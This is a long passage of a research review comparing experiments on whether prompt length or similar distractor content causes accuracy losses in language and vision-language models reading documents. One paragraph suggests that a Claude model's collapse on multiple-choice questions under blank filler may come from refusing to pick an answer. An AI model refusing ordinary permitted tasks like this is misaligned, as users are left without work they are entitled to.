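| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.674 | 0.578 | 0.693 |
| InternVL3-78B | 0.451 | 0.460 | 0.455 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.174 | 0.135 | 0.188 |

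The abstract says that the middle third was hardest for five of six models, but in these figures it was hardest for five of eight. Of the other three, GPT-4o did equally badly in the middle and last thirds, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got steadily worse towards the end, and InternVL3-78B's performance hardly changed.

Most of the differences are small given the number of questions. Each third has about 200, so for most of these models a gap of less than eight to ten points could easily be chance. Gemini's seven-point dip in the middle, which Verma and colleagues compare to the 2023 effect, is small enough to be chance. The clearest result is Qwen3.5-VL-122B's 18.5-point drop from the first third to the middle. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 11.7-point drop from the first third to the last is also probably more than chance.

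Liu and colleagues moved the same passage to different positions, but the three thirds here contain different charts. If charts near the start of a generated report are simpler, a model would score higher on them even if position had no effect. The hardest third differs between models, which counts against chart difficulty as a full explanation, though it could still account for part of the pattern.

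Position therefore probably matters for some vision-language models, but they don't share a U-shaped curve. None of the models in the table is from the GPT-6, Claude 5 or Gemini 4 families, so we don't know how strong the effect is in the best models of late 2026.

### The strongest models of late 2026

VELD-QA tests several newer models. Paid annotators wrote 15,000 questions about 5,859 real PDFs and, for nearly all the questions, marked the pages that support the answer (the gold pages). In multi-page documents, a median of 1.7% of the pages are gold pages. Sourati and colleagues tested nine models on 1,452 of the questions, giving them either the gold pages, the top three pages from a retriever, or the whole document. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers and gave half credit for partly correct ones. The figures are percentages.

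| Reader | Gold pages | Top three pages | All pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.7 | 74.9 | 79.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 81.2 | 74.9 | 78.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.2 | 72.5 | 75.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.0 | 71.3 | 72.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.0 | 59.4 | 56.0 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 73.9 | 66.4 | 53.2 |

No model scored above 21.4% without the document, so memory and guessing explain little of the models' performance. Muse Glimmer 30B, an open model from Meta, matched Gemini 2.5 Pro when given only the gold pages, but its score fell by over 20 points when it was given the whole document.

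The three newest models did better with all pages than with the top three. Sourati and colleagues split documents of more than eight pages into batches and had the model combine its findings afterwards, so this result doesn't show that the models can take in a hundred pages at once. The advantage was 5 to 8 points for documents of up to 100 pages, but only 1.6 to 3.5 points for longer ones. Part of it may come from weak search, because these three models used ColPali, which put 83% of the gold pages in its top three, while most of the other models used a retriever that put 88% there.

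Missing evidence hurt the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra far more than one or two extra pages did. When the top three pages lacked at least one gold page, these models scored 35 to 39 points lower than they did with the gold pages. When the top three included every gold page, the models scored only 1.9 to 4.2 points lower.

By contrast, even with every gold page present, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 25.9 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 19.9. In 87% of these errors, the model cited the correct page but gave a wrong value from it. This looks more like in-context interference than a selection failure, although the model may still have picked the wrong row of the right table. A fault in the pipeline is unlikely because prompts and image resolution were the same in both settings, and the gap disappeared on the single-page chart questions, where both settings supply the same page.

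Better readers therefore seem to have much less of this weakness, at least with three pages. Sourati and colleagues didn't test Gemini 4, and their results don't show whether better readers would also resist twenty similar pages.

Even the best model lost almost a fifth of the marks when given only the gold pages. Tables were the hardest material. Adding a typed copy of the relevant tables to the same pages raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on table questions by 13.2 points, and on tables from financial reports from 27.7% to 68.5%. Norvik's research table is of this kind. The typed copy also identifies which table to use, so legibility doesn't explain the whole gain.

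Other current tests give much lower scores. GDP.pdf has 100 tasks based on PDFs from professional work, including leases, data sheets and clinical guidelines. In November 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol led Surge AI's *GDP.pdf* leaderboard with 35%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 34.2%. Gemini 4 Argon scored 28.4% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 27.6%. In Artificial Analysis' separate run, *GDP.pdf Benchmark*, Gemini 4 Neon had the best score, 33.4%. With only 100 tasks, differences of a few points between models mean little.

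These numbers understate how well the models read. Surge AI kept a task only if at least two frontier models had failed it, and a model passes only if its answer meets every item on a checklist. In an earlier Surge AI table, GPT-5.5 passed 25% of the tasks but met 77% of the individual criteria. The tasks also involve interpreting footnotes, floor plans and superseded clauses, so a failure may have nothing to do with the number of pages.

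Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*, which uses long, fragmented medical records, comes closer to testing how models combine many documents. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest pass rate, 43.9%, and GPT-6 Astra had 41.7%. In a separate test, GPT-6 Astra found nearly every needle in a million tokens of text, so its failures on *MLCR-AA* probably have more to do with judging and combining evidence than with finding a passage, though the two tests differ in too many ways to be sure.

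### How the set-up changes a score

Some of the difference between models comes from how the experimenters present the pages. Verma and colleagues joined every five pages of a report into one tall image, because some models limit the size or number of images. This could put a model at a disadvantage if its software shrinks large images. They repeated the test with other strip lengths for three models:

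| Pages per image | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.369 | 0.374 | 0.258 |
| 2 | 0.474 | 0.396 | 0.288 |
| 5 | 0.725 | 0.386 | 0.314 |
| 10 | 0.792 | 0.354 | 0.312 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro is about as accurate as GPT-4o, a much older model, with one page per image, and more than twice as accurate with ten. The reports and questions are the same in every row. Verma and colleagues conclude that Gemini needs several pages together in one image, but they don't establish why. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better with five pages per image than with one. There is no such comparison for GPT-5.4, so its score of 0.423 may not be the best it can do.

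Scores also depend on the wording of the prompt. The standard instructions asked for an answer of two to four sentences without an explanation. When Verma and colleagues removed these instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 0.314 to 0.422 overall, and from 0.337 to 0.515 on multi-hop questions. A reader of the main results might have mistaken the effect of the instructions for a weakness in combining evidence.

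Whether the model receives pages as images or as text can matter even more. GPT-4o answered 36.0% of the multi-hop questions correctly from images, but 79.8% from text copied out of the same PDFs. On chart questions it did better from images, with 45.7% correct compared with 29.7% from text. This suggests that GPT-4o could do most of the multi-hop reasoning and that using images lowered its score. But the text input was also shorter, because it stopped at 60,000 characters, probably about half of a typical report. The text version also left out 263 questions because of processing failures.

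*A Task-Centric Survey of Long-Document Visual Question Answering* (2026) treats the loss of visual detail and the scattering of evidence across pages as separate problems, but a single accuracy score combines them. If a model gives the wrong amount for Norvik's research spending, a benchmark counts one error, whatever the cause. Page labels like those in VELD-QA can identify the cases where the page was missing, but not why errors remain when every gold page is present. Going from the gold pages to three retrieved pages both lengthens the input and adds competing content, so the labels can't separate the two effects.

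## Length or competing content: controlled experiments with text

Suppose Norvik's reader receives page 31 along with nine other research tables. The extra tables lengthen the prompt and add nine sets of similar figures. If length causes the errors, removing any of the extra pages should help, but if the similar figures cause them, the designer has to remove those tables in particular.

A matched-length control separates the two causes. The experimenter keeps the gold passage and the total amount of text the same, and changes only what the distractors say. One prompt would contain page 31 and the nine other research tables, and another would contain page 31 and nine equally long pages from bread cookbooks. If A(G) is the accuracy with the gold passage alone, A(G+R) the accuracy with random distractors and A(G+H) the accuracy with hard negatives, the total loss splits into two parts:

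$$A(G) - A(G{+}H) = [A(G) - A(G{+}R)] + [A(G{+}R) - A(G{+}H)]$$

The first bracket is the loss from adding unrelated text, and the second is the further loss from making that text similar to the gold passage. If the scores were 80%, 74% and 60%, unrelated text would account for 6 points of the 20-point loss and similarity for the other 14.

The first bracket does not measure length alone, because even a cookbook page has content that could affect the answer. Some experimenters therefore use emptier filler such as blank space, and *Back to the Question* (2026) describes a visual version that uses solid black images. The split between the effects of length and competing content can also change with prompt length, because a similar table might do more harm in a long prompt than in a short one.

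### Filler with almost nothing in it

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* makes the strongest case that length itself is harmful. Du, Tian and colleagues took short problems and inserted filler between the evidence, which came first, and the question. They used school maths problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions (MMLU), short programming tasks (HumanEval) and a task of their own, in which the model adds up three of fifty listed numbers. The first filler they used was essays by the investor Paul Graham.

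Du and colleagues also asked the model to recite the evidence and the question, and counted any difference from the original as a failure. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly, as many as it did without filler. Yet its accuracy on them dropped by 24.2%. On the adding task, its accuracy fell by nearly 60 points within 7,000 tokens, while its recitation score fell by only 8. Overall, they report performance drops of 13.9% to 85%.

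The models recited the evidence in a separate run, so a model that can recite it on request might still overlook part of it while solving the problem. To reduce distraction further, they replaced the essays with spaces. Llama and Mistral-7B usually did better with spaces than with essays, but with 30,000 spaces both models still lost at least 7 points on every task. Finally, they masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with 30,000 tokens of masked filler or spaces.

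| Reader | Filler | Adding numbers | GSM8K | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | masked | −50.0 | −19.6 | −21.1 | −50.0 |
| Mistral-7B | masked | −34.0 | −15.1 | −11.8 | −7.9 |
| GPT-4o | spaces | 0.0 | −7.0 | −1.0 | −3.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 | spaces | 0.0 | +6.2 | −3.9 | −1.8 |
| Claude | spaces | −4.8 | −6.0 | −67.6 | −4.8 |

Masked tokens receive no attention, so they can't compete with the evidence or dilute the attention it gets. The only remaining difference from the short prompt is the distance between the evidence and the question. Du and colleagues connect the drop to earlier work on position, which suggests that training leaves models less able to handle large distances. But distance doesn't fully explain the drop, because Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral up to 17 with the spaces first and the evidence right before the question.

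Results for the closed models were uneven. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 lost little on most tasks, and Gemini improved on GSM8K. Claude's MMLU score fell from 82.2% to 14.6%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It may often have refused to choose an option rather than choosing a wrong one. In an example from the paper, a model given 25,000 spaces correctly notes that x2 equals 100, then says it can't work out x3 because it doesn't know x2. The Claude figures may also be unreliable, because the adding and HumanEval rows are identical at every length, which looks like a copying error. Du and colleagues did not run the recitation test on closed models, which sometimes refused to recite, so they established near-perfect recall only for the two small open models.

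These experiments show that distance and length can harm some models without any competing content, but the size of the harm may not carry over to retrieved passages. No retriever returns 30,000 spaces, and a model has probably seen very little text like that in training, so it could fail because the input is strange rather than because it is long. Masking is also unnatural, since it leaves a huge gap between two pieces of text. Llama lost 50 points on HumanEval with masked filler but only 19.4 with spaces at the same length, so the form of the filler matters. The essays are natural text, but they bring back the content that the spaces were meant to remove.

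### Longer prompts made of ordinary text

Length often reduces accuracy much less when the filler is ordinary text. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, gave nine models GSM8K problems surrounded by up to 64,000 tokens of other text. When the target problem came last, after a long run of other maths problems with solutions, every model solved 86 to 100% of the target problems. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, solved 92% with no filler and 94% with 64,000 tokens of it. Each score rests on only 50 problems, so small losses could go unnoticed, but a general loss of 20 points would show. The whole problem stayed together at the end of the input, as it did when Du and colleagues put their spaces before the problem.

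*Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) also finds that performance barely changed when noise raised the average length of each item from 136 to 326 tokens. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) padded Korean spelling questions to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens and concludes that length is not a problem for all models. Some models did much worse when the padding was in English, so supposedly neutral filler can have an effect separate from the length it adds.

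Added context seems to reduce accuracy more on harder tasks. In *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026), accuracy on single-passage SQuAD questions stayed fairly stable as distractors lengthened the context from 256 to 2,048 tokens, but accuracy on HotpotQA's multi-hop questions fell substantially. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) tested newer models on olympiad-level maths. When other material accompanied the problem, performance dropped by 9% for gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking, 12% for Qwen3.5-27B and 15% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The models also used up to 74% fewer reasoning tokens on average for the same problems. Extra context may therefore hurt performance even when the task requires no retrieval, by making the model stop reasoning too early, although the experiment doesn't prove that the shorter reasoning caused the errors.

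If a long prompt lowers accuracy, shortening it should help. Du and colleagues had the model recite the relevant evidence first, then answer from a fresh prompt that held only the recitation and the question. When the original prompt contained 26,250 tokens of essay filler, this method raised Mistral's GSM8K accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points on two sets of document questions from the RULER benchmark.

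This doesn't isolate length either, because the fresh prompt also leaves out the essays' content. Mistral improved from 70.6% to 76.2% even when there was no filler to remove, so some of the benefit comes from working in two steps. The method also depends on accurate recitation. If the model recites Norvik's 2020 table instead of the 2021 one, the fresh prompt won't contain the answer.

### Similar passages against unrelated ones

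Du and colleagues measured the effect of length. Measuring the effect of competing content requires comparing equal amounts of similar and unrelated passages. Cuconasu and colleagues did this with Wikipedia passages of about 100 words. Llama 2 answered 56.4% of questions correctly from the gold passage alone. With 18 random passages added and the gold passage next to the question, it answered 55.9% correctly, but with 18 similar, distracting passages it answered only 37.8%, so nearly all of the loss came from similarity.

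The position of the gold passage changed how much of the accuracy loss came from length and how much from competing content. When the gold passage came first, far from the question, accuracy was 34.7% with random passages and 23.5% with distracting ones. Unrelated text lowered accuracy by about 22 points, and using similar passages instead lowered it by a further 11. A single experiment can therefore support either explanation, depending on where the gold passage is placed.

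The reported gain from random passages was clearest for MPT, another small model. It scored 21.5% with the gold passage alone and 29.3% with four random passages added. Cuconasu and colleagues found that even adding sentences of random words to retrieved passages helped. They suggested that a model may focus its attention too narrowly in a short prompt, and that noise might prevent this.

In *The Powerless Noise*, Mazuryk and colleagues reproduced the gain from adding random passages but found a simpler explanation: the score without them was artificially low. The original experiments limited answers to 15 tokens, told the model to reply "NO-RES" if it found no answer, and fed chat models raw text without the usual chat format. Under these conditions, Llama 3 scored 14.6% with the gold passage alone and 68.7% with 12 random passages added. With the gold passage alone, however, 73.6% of its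 outputs were placeholder text, such as a row of underscores.

Mazuryk and colleagues then used the chat format, allowed 100 tokens and removed the "NO-RES" instruction. Five models scored 81 to 87% with the gold passage alone, and adding 14 random passages lowered their scores by 0.2 to 2.6 points. With different wording, Qwen2.5 still gained about two points from the random passages, but the other four models lost accuracy. The benefit of random documents therefore looks mostly like an artefact. The corrected set-up did not include distracting passages, so we don't know how much of the 18-point gap between similar and random passages would remain.

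*Toward Optimal Search and Retrieval for RAG* (2024) contradicts both halves of the original result. Adding noisy documents to gold ones made Mistral's answers worse at every level of similarity to the question, with no obvious link between similarity and the size of the loss. The experiment used five gold documents per question and ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need long answers. The results might differ because a long answer built from five documents gives irrelevant text more chances to interfere, but nobody has tested this directly.

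### How much a matched control recovers

In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) started with a hard context and made it easier, whereas most studies of distractors start with unrelated text and make it harder. Each prompt had one gold snippet from SQuAD and 19 others, all 50 words long. In the hard version, the 19 were BM25's top-ranked snippets that didn't contain the answer. The control kept four of these and replaced the other 15 with low-ranked snippets from the same collection. Both versions were about 1,500 tokens long.

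| Reader | Gold only | 19 hard negatives | 4 hard, 15 less similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 52.5 | 24.5 | 30.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.5 | 22.0 | 26.5 |

Easier distractors recovered 6 of the 28 percentage points that Phi-2 had lost in exact-match accuracy (95% confidence interval 1 to 11) and 4.5 of the 29.5 that Qwen2.5 had lost (−0.5 to 9.5, which includes zero). The gain was clearer in how often the output contained the right answer anywhere, which rose by 7 points for Phi-2 and 9 for Qwen2.5. So similar content does harm at a fixed length, but most of the loss remains even with easier distractors.

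Length may not explain the rest, because the control still has four hard negatives, and a few may cause most of the harm. Cuconasu and colleagues tested Llama 2 with the gold passage next to the question. The gap between random and distracting passages was 5.8 points with one added passage, 14.3 with four and 18.0 with six, and it hardly changed after that. If Phi-2 behaves similarly, replacing 15 of 19 hard negatives would leave most of their effect in place.

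Exact match also exaggerates the failure. With 19 hard negatives, 70% of Phi-2's outputs contained the right answer, but only 24.5% matched it exactly. A model that gives the right answer in a full sentence fails exact match even when it picked the right passage.

Repantis and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5's exact-match recovery disappeared with 80-word snippets. There was very little to recover, since 19 hard negatives lowered its score only from 31.0% to 29.5%. The researchers suggest that longer snippets preserve more of the surrounding text and make the passages easier to distinguish. The gold-only score was also 20 points lower than with 50-word snippets, so the model was already failing many questions before any distractors were added.

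### The first tenth of the hard negatives

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, kept the context length fixed, at up to 128,000 tokens, and raised the share of hard negatives. Each context contained one gold passage and a mixture of hard negatives and easier text, which was either random passages or the same few sentences about grass and sky, repeated. For Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, the first 10% of the hard negatives caused 58% of the total loss in performance. They would have caused 10% if each hard negative did equal harm. The curve was similarly steep at first for most of the models and question sets, including the larger Qwen3-Next-80B.

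At that length, 10% is roughly a hundred passages, far more than most pipelines retrieve. Even so, a filter that removes half the hard negatives may barely help, because the remaining half is more than enough to hurt performance.

Gao and colleagues' filtering tests give the best evidence in this literature that the volume of ordinary text also matters. One test began with 131,000 tokens, 20% hard negatives and 80% random passages. Accuracy rose when they removed only random passages and kept all 26,000 tokens of hard negatives. In the reverse test, they began with 80% hard negatives and removed only those. The two tests produced nearly the same gains down to 47,000 tokens. Removing hard negatives helped more only at 27,000 tokens, when they made up just 3% of the context.

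In a third test, they shortened the context while holding the share of hard negatives at 20%, 50% or 80%. Accuracy rose along almost the same curve at all three shares, which they attribute to length. But shortening the context at a fixed share also removes most of the hard negatives, so this test isolates the effect of length less well than removing random passages does. All three tests used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

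Other work at a fixed length also finds that content matters. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) compared four kinds of distractor, from unrelated filler to records about people who share the right person's surname, and found that accuracy depended on which kind filled a context of 300 records (about 20,000 tokens). *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025) reports that a long-context version of Qwen2.5-7B did worse as distractors became denser. In *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026), irrelevant text lowered the model's internal score for the right answer, but this effect levelled off after about 50 tokens.

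### Whole documents as distractors

These passages are much shorter than the documents a business pipeline handles. Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) used whole documents and more recent readers in *MUDDLE*. They took 270 questions about 85 documents from MMLongBench-Doc and gave the model either the source document alone or the source document with two or four others, which were either hard negatives or random distractors. The random distractors were hard negatives collected for other questions, so they came from the same sources and had a similar range of lengths. A second model judged whether each answer was correct.

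| Reader | Source alone | 2 hard | 2 random | 4 hard | 4 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 0.763 | 0.737 | 0.767 | 0.707 | 0.748 |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 0.733 | 0.711 | 0.722 | 0.726 | 0.711 |
| grok-4.3 | 0.744 | 0.733 | 0.726 | 0.682 | 0.707 |

Adding four random documents lowered gpt-5-mini's score by 1.5 points, and using similar documents (hard distractors) instead lowered it by another 4.1 points, or about 11 of 270 questions. Pooled over two and four documents, the difference between hard and random distractors is statistically significant for this model (p = 0.016). Gemini-3.5-flash did slightly better with hard distractors than with random ones at four documents, but the difference is only four questions and is better read as no clear effect than as a benefit. Grok-4.3 did better with one type of distractor at two documents and with the other at four.

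By median character count, prompts with hard negatives were 11% longer than prompts with random documents when there were two distractors, and 6% longer when there were four. Luo and colleagues say they therefore can't fully separate the effects of length and similarity. But for gpt-5-mini, four random documents added about 246,000 characters and lowered the score by 1.5 points. If the drop is proportional to length, the extra 21,000 characters in the hard-negative version would account for only about a tenth of a point.

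The distractor test used text that software extracted from the PDFs. Prompts with images often exceeded the providers' size limits, so Luo and colleagues tested only the source document as images. They also left out questions that need a graph. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a vision-language model performs when it receives many page images.

MUDDLE's hard negatives are probably less confusing than the other nine Norvik reports would be. Luo and colleagues rejected any document that shared too much of its vocabulary with the source, and annual reports from one company repeat whole paragraphs from year to year. The prompts also included the full source document, so even the source-only baseline, with a median of 35 pages, had many irrelevant pages. The test therefore measures the effect of adding other documents to a long one, and can't show how much accuracy the model had already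 lost by receiving more than the gold page.

### When length and competition combine

The effect of length may also depend on how closely the relevant text matches the question. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, on finding a relevant passage (the "needle") hidden in essays or scientific papers. Accuracy fell as the surrounding text grew, even though the needle and the question stayed the same, and it fell faster when the needle's wording was less similar to the question.

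Chroma wrote four false leads for one question about the best writing advice from a college classmate. One gave a professor's advice instead, and another gave the classmate's worst advice. A single false lead lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the harm grew as the input got longer. If that holds more widely, a matched-length test at 2,000 tokens will underestimate the harm that similar passages do at 100,000.

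Models also did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text. Length can't explain this either, because shuffling hardly changed the amount or topic of the text. In a more realistic test on chat histories, models scored much higher when given about 300 relevant tokens than when given the full 113,000. But the full histories sometimes contained misleading passages as well as unrelated ones, so this comparison again mixes the effects of length and competing content.

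Chroma sells retrieval software and benefits if customers believe that long prompts work badly. It published its code, and independent studies find similar declines, so there is no particular reason to dismiss the results. However, the false-lead tests used very few needles, and the models tested date from 2025, before GPT-6 Astra achieved near-perfect scores on MRCR v2.

Zhang and colleagues found a larger combined effect of length and competing content when they moved the maths problem from the end of the prompt to the middle. When 64,000 tokens of news and encyclopedia text surrounded the problem, MiMo-v2-Flash did about as well as with the problem at the end. When the same amount of solved maths problems surrounded it, accuracy fell by 88 points, to 8%. The drop was only 12 points at 8,000 tokens, so similar content did far more harm in a longer prompt. Across the five models in the first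 round, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle position matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems.

Three of the four newer models that Zhang and colleagues tested lost almost no points when the surrounding problems came with solutions, even at 64,000 tokens. When the surrounding problems had no solutions, all four lost between 16 and 56 points. The models may have failed to identify which question to answer. When the researchers put a second copy of the target problem at the end of an 8,000-token prompt, all nine models came within four points of their normal scores. A typical retrieval prompt also ends with the user's question, so the large drops are a poor guide to what a pipeline would lose.

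### The studies side by side

The table gives the two parts of the loss, in percentage points, for the studies that report enough figures. Its last column compares similar and less similar text at about equal length.

| Study and reader | Added text | Effect of unrelated text | Further effect of similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 30,000 masked tokens | −19.6 to −50.0 | not tested |
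| Cuconasu and colleagues, Llama 2, gold last | 18 passages | −0.5 | −18.1 |
| *The Powerless Noise*, five models | 14 passages | −0.2 to −2.6 | not tested |
| Repantis and colleagues, Phi-2 | 19 snippets | −22.0 (includes 4 hard) | −6.0 |
| Luo and colleagues, gpt-5-mini | 4 documents | −1.5 | −4.1 |
| Luo and colleagues, gemini-3.5-flash | 4 documents | −2.2 | +1.5 |
| Luo and colleagues, grok-4.3 | 4 documents | −3.7 | −2.5 |

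Similar text usually does more harm than the same amount of unrelated text, across different questions, lengths and ways of choosing distractors. Estimates of the harm from unrelated text range from almost nothing to 50 points, and the largest come from tests of small models with unnatural filler. The tests by Gao and colleagues are an important exception, because removing ordinary random passages helped, but they also used small models, and their prompts were longer than most retrieval prompts.

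Similar text seems to hurt newer readers less. It lowered Llama 2's score by 18 points, but lowered the scores of the three models in MUDDLE by about four at most. The improvement is probably real, but the experiments also differ in their scoring and prompts, and a strict exact-match rule makes older models look worse. A good result on four documents also doesn't rule out larger losses when the evidence is a single table cell among ten nearly identical ones.

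Measurements of reasoning length suggest that prompt length and competing content may cause failures in different ways. In *Reasoning Shift*, models reasoned less when the prompt contained extra material. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that models reasoned more, and less accurately, as distractors became more similar to the question, while longer distractors did not lengthen the output. A model given a long prompt might therefore fail because it stops reasoning too soon, while a model given nine wrong research tables might fail because it spends its effort on those tables.

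## Length or competing content: controlled experiments with images

The text experiments can't settle what would happen if Norvik's reader received the ten research tables as page images. Developers usually train a vision-language model on single images first and add multi-image inputs later, so its weaknesses may differ from those of a language model. In 2026, two groups of researchers used images to test whether length or competing content causes the loss, and their first answers were opposite. In *More Images, More Problems?*, Das, Bulat and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to input length. In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues attribute about three quarters of it to what the other images show.

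### Fewer visual tokens, better counts

Das and colleagues built MIMIC, a benchmark of 13,800 questions about everyday photographs from COCO, a public collection in which people have marked and labelled the objects. A program can therefore put together any set of photographs and work out the right answer from the labels. In the main task, the model receives several photographs and has to count all the objects of one type, such as dogs, across them. Only the exact total is correct. If the question is about dogs, any photograph without a dog is a distractor.

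The open models LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2-VL and InternVL2 all got worse as the number of photographs rose from 2 to 35. When a single photograph contained all the objects, LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy fell from 79.0% with one distractor to 66.5% with 34. When two photographs contained them, it fell from 75.0% to 12.5%.

Adding photographs makes the input longer and gives the model more images to tell apart. To separate these effects, Das and colleagues kept the number of photographs at ten, three of them with the objects, and shortened the input by pooling. Pooling by a factor of four replaces every four neighbouring visual tokens with their average. LLaVA-OneVision uses about 730 tokens per photograph, so pooling by four reduces ten photographs from about 7,300 tokens to about 1,800.

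Every model counted better when averaging cut the number of tokens by a factor of four to eight, even though averaging discards detail. LLaVA-OneVision did best when all ten photographs together took up about as many tokens as one or two normally do.

The loss of detail might have helped by itself, for example by removing background clutter. To test this, Das and colleagues shrank each photograph and enlarged it again, which blurs it without changing the number of tokens. Blurring did not produce the same gains, so they attribute the gains to the shorter input.

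They also joined the photographs into one large grid with about the same number of tokens, which had no consistent effect on counting. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 36.6% with separate photographs and 35.8% with the grid, while LLaVA-OneVision-7B gained seven points and InternVL2-8B lost four. Splitting the input into separate images therefore doesn't seem to be the main problem.

Pooling shortens the input, but it also cuts the seven distractors from about 5,100 tokens to 1,300, which leaves much less competing content. A blurred street scene still takes up 730 tokens, so the blur control can't show whether the models improved because the input was shorter or because fewer of its tokens came from distractors. The control also blurs the photographs with the dogs in them, which could hide any benefit from weaker distractors.

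Another MIMIC task provides evidence against length as a general explanation. The model has to name the kind of object that appears in every photograph, so all of the input is relevant and there are no distractors. Performance stayed largely stable as the number of photographs grew, although extra photographs may also help on this task by ruling out wrong candidates.

### Objects spread over several photographs

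The largest losses in MIMIC appear when the model has to combine photographs. In one version of the counting task, Das and colleagues kept the number of photographs at seven and the total number of objects at two, three or four, and varied only how many photographs contained the objects. Every model got worse as the objects were spread across more photographs. With four objects in four different photographs, LLaVA-OneVision gave the right total only 9% of the time.

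Length can't explain this, because the input always has seven photographs. Distractors can't explain it either, since spreading four objects across four photographs instead of one reduces the number of distractors from six to three.

Accuracy declines partly because each additional relevant photograph gives the model another chance to make a mistake. With one relevant photograph and one distractor, the model counts correctly 79% of the time. If it were equally accurate on each of four photographs and its errors were independent, it would get all four right 39% of the time (0.79⁴). The actual rate is far lower, at 9%, though the comparison is rough because the 79% comes from a different set of questions. Das and colleagues suggest that the models rely on one or a few photographs and neglect the others.

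LLaVA-OneVision-72B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B all did well when one photograph contained all the objects and worse when the objects were spread across several. Among these three models, being larger or newer was not enough to solve the problem.

Training on similar tasks helps a lot. Das and colleagues trained LLaVA-OneVision on about 197,000 generated questions of the same four types as MIMIC's, mixed with ordinary training data. Its accuracy with four objects in four photographs rose from 9% to 45.8%. The benefit was not limited to MIMIC, since the 7B version also improved from 41.7% to 51.3% on MuirBench, another benchmark with several images per question.

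### Black images in place of real ones

Huynh and colleagues studied a simpler case, in which one image contains everything needed for the answer. They took 9,052 questions from five benchmarks: 1,500 counting questions from MIMIC, and the rest from CLEVR (sizes of computer-drawn shapes), What'sUp (relative positions of objects), and CV-Bench and BLINK (various visual skills). They turned all of these into multiple-choice questions with a single target image, and tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3-8B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B.

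Each model answered every question with the target image alone, and then with one, two, three and five distractors added. The distractors usually came from the same benchmark or from similar photographs, and the target's position was random. MIMIC supplies its own distractors. For the other benchmarks, the researchers rejected any distractor that could be used to answer the question.

They also gave every image the same limit of 1,280 visual tokens, regardless of how many images appeared together. In a single-image check, this limit changed accuracy by at most half a point. The target therefore stayed as legible with five distractors as on its own, unlike the pages that Yu and colleagues squeezed into one image.

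Huynh and colleagues repeated each question with the options in rotated order, because a model may favour a certain option letter. Mean accuracy is the share of these attempts that the model gets right. Circular accuracy is the share of questions that it gets right in every rotation.

Adding one distractor image lowered accuracy by an average of 3.7 points across the models and benchmarks, and adding five lowered it by 13.3. As a matched-length control, Huynh and colleagues then replaced the distractors with solid black images of the same dimensions, which kept the number and position of all visual tokens but removed the distractors' content. One black image lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, and five lowered it by 3.2. The content of the five distractors therefore accounts for about 10.1 of the 13.3 points, or 76%.

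The losses vary widely by benchmark. These figures are percentage points, averaged over the three models.

| Questions | Loss with five real distractors | Loss with five black images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| What'sUp | 27.0 | 6.1 | 20.9 |
| CLEVR | 13.0 | 1.5 | 11.4 |
| CV-Bench | 12.2 | 2.7 | 9.5 |
| MIMIC | 7.4 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| BLINK | 7.1 | 1.5 | 5.6 |

Black images, like the blank spaces that Du and colleagues put into text prompts, are unusual and probably very easy to ignore, so an unrelated photograph might do more harm than a black image of the same size. The real distractors are also less distracting than the nine extra research tables would be, because Huynh and colleagues picked them at random from a filtered pool.

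### Why the two answers differ

MIMIC is the only benchmark in both studies, and length matters more there. Qwen2.5-VL lost 5.2 points on the MIMIC questions with real distractors and 4.0 with black images, so length accounts for about three quarters of its loss. Length accounts for just over half of InternVL3's loss and about a third of LLaVA-OneVision's.

Yet black images did more harm on What'sUp than on MIMIC. MIMIC differs mainly in how little harm the content of its distractors does, probably because the task is counting. A photograph without dogs adds nothing to a count of dogs, so a model that counts across all six images can get the right total without identifying the relevant one. To say where a wineglass is, the model needs the right image, and objects in the others could lead it to a wrong position.

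Das and colleagues removed tokens from images that still had content, while Huynh and colleagues removed the content and kept the tokens. Their results could both be explained if extra tokens do harm mostly when they carry content the model might use. Having fewer of those tokens would then help, and adding empty ones would do little harm. This is only an inference, because neither group ran both tests on the same questions. Pooling the distractors while leaving the target at full detail would be a useful next step.

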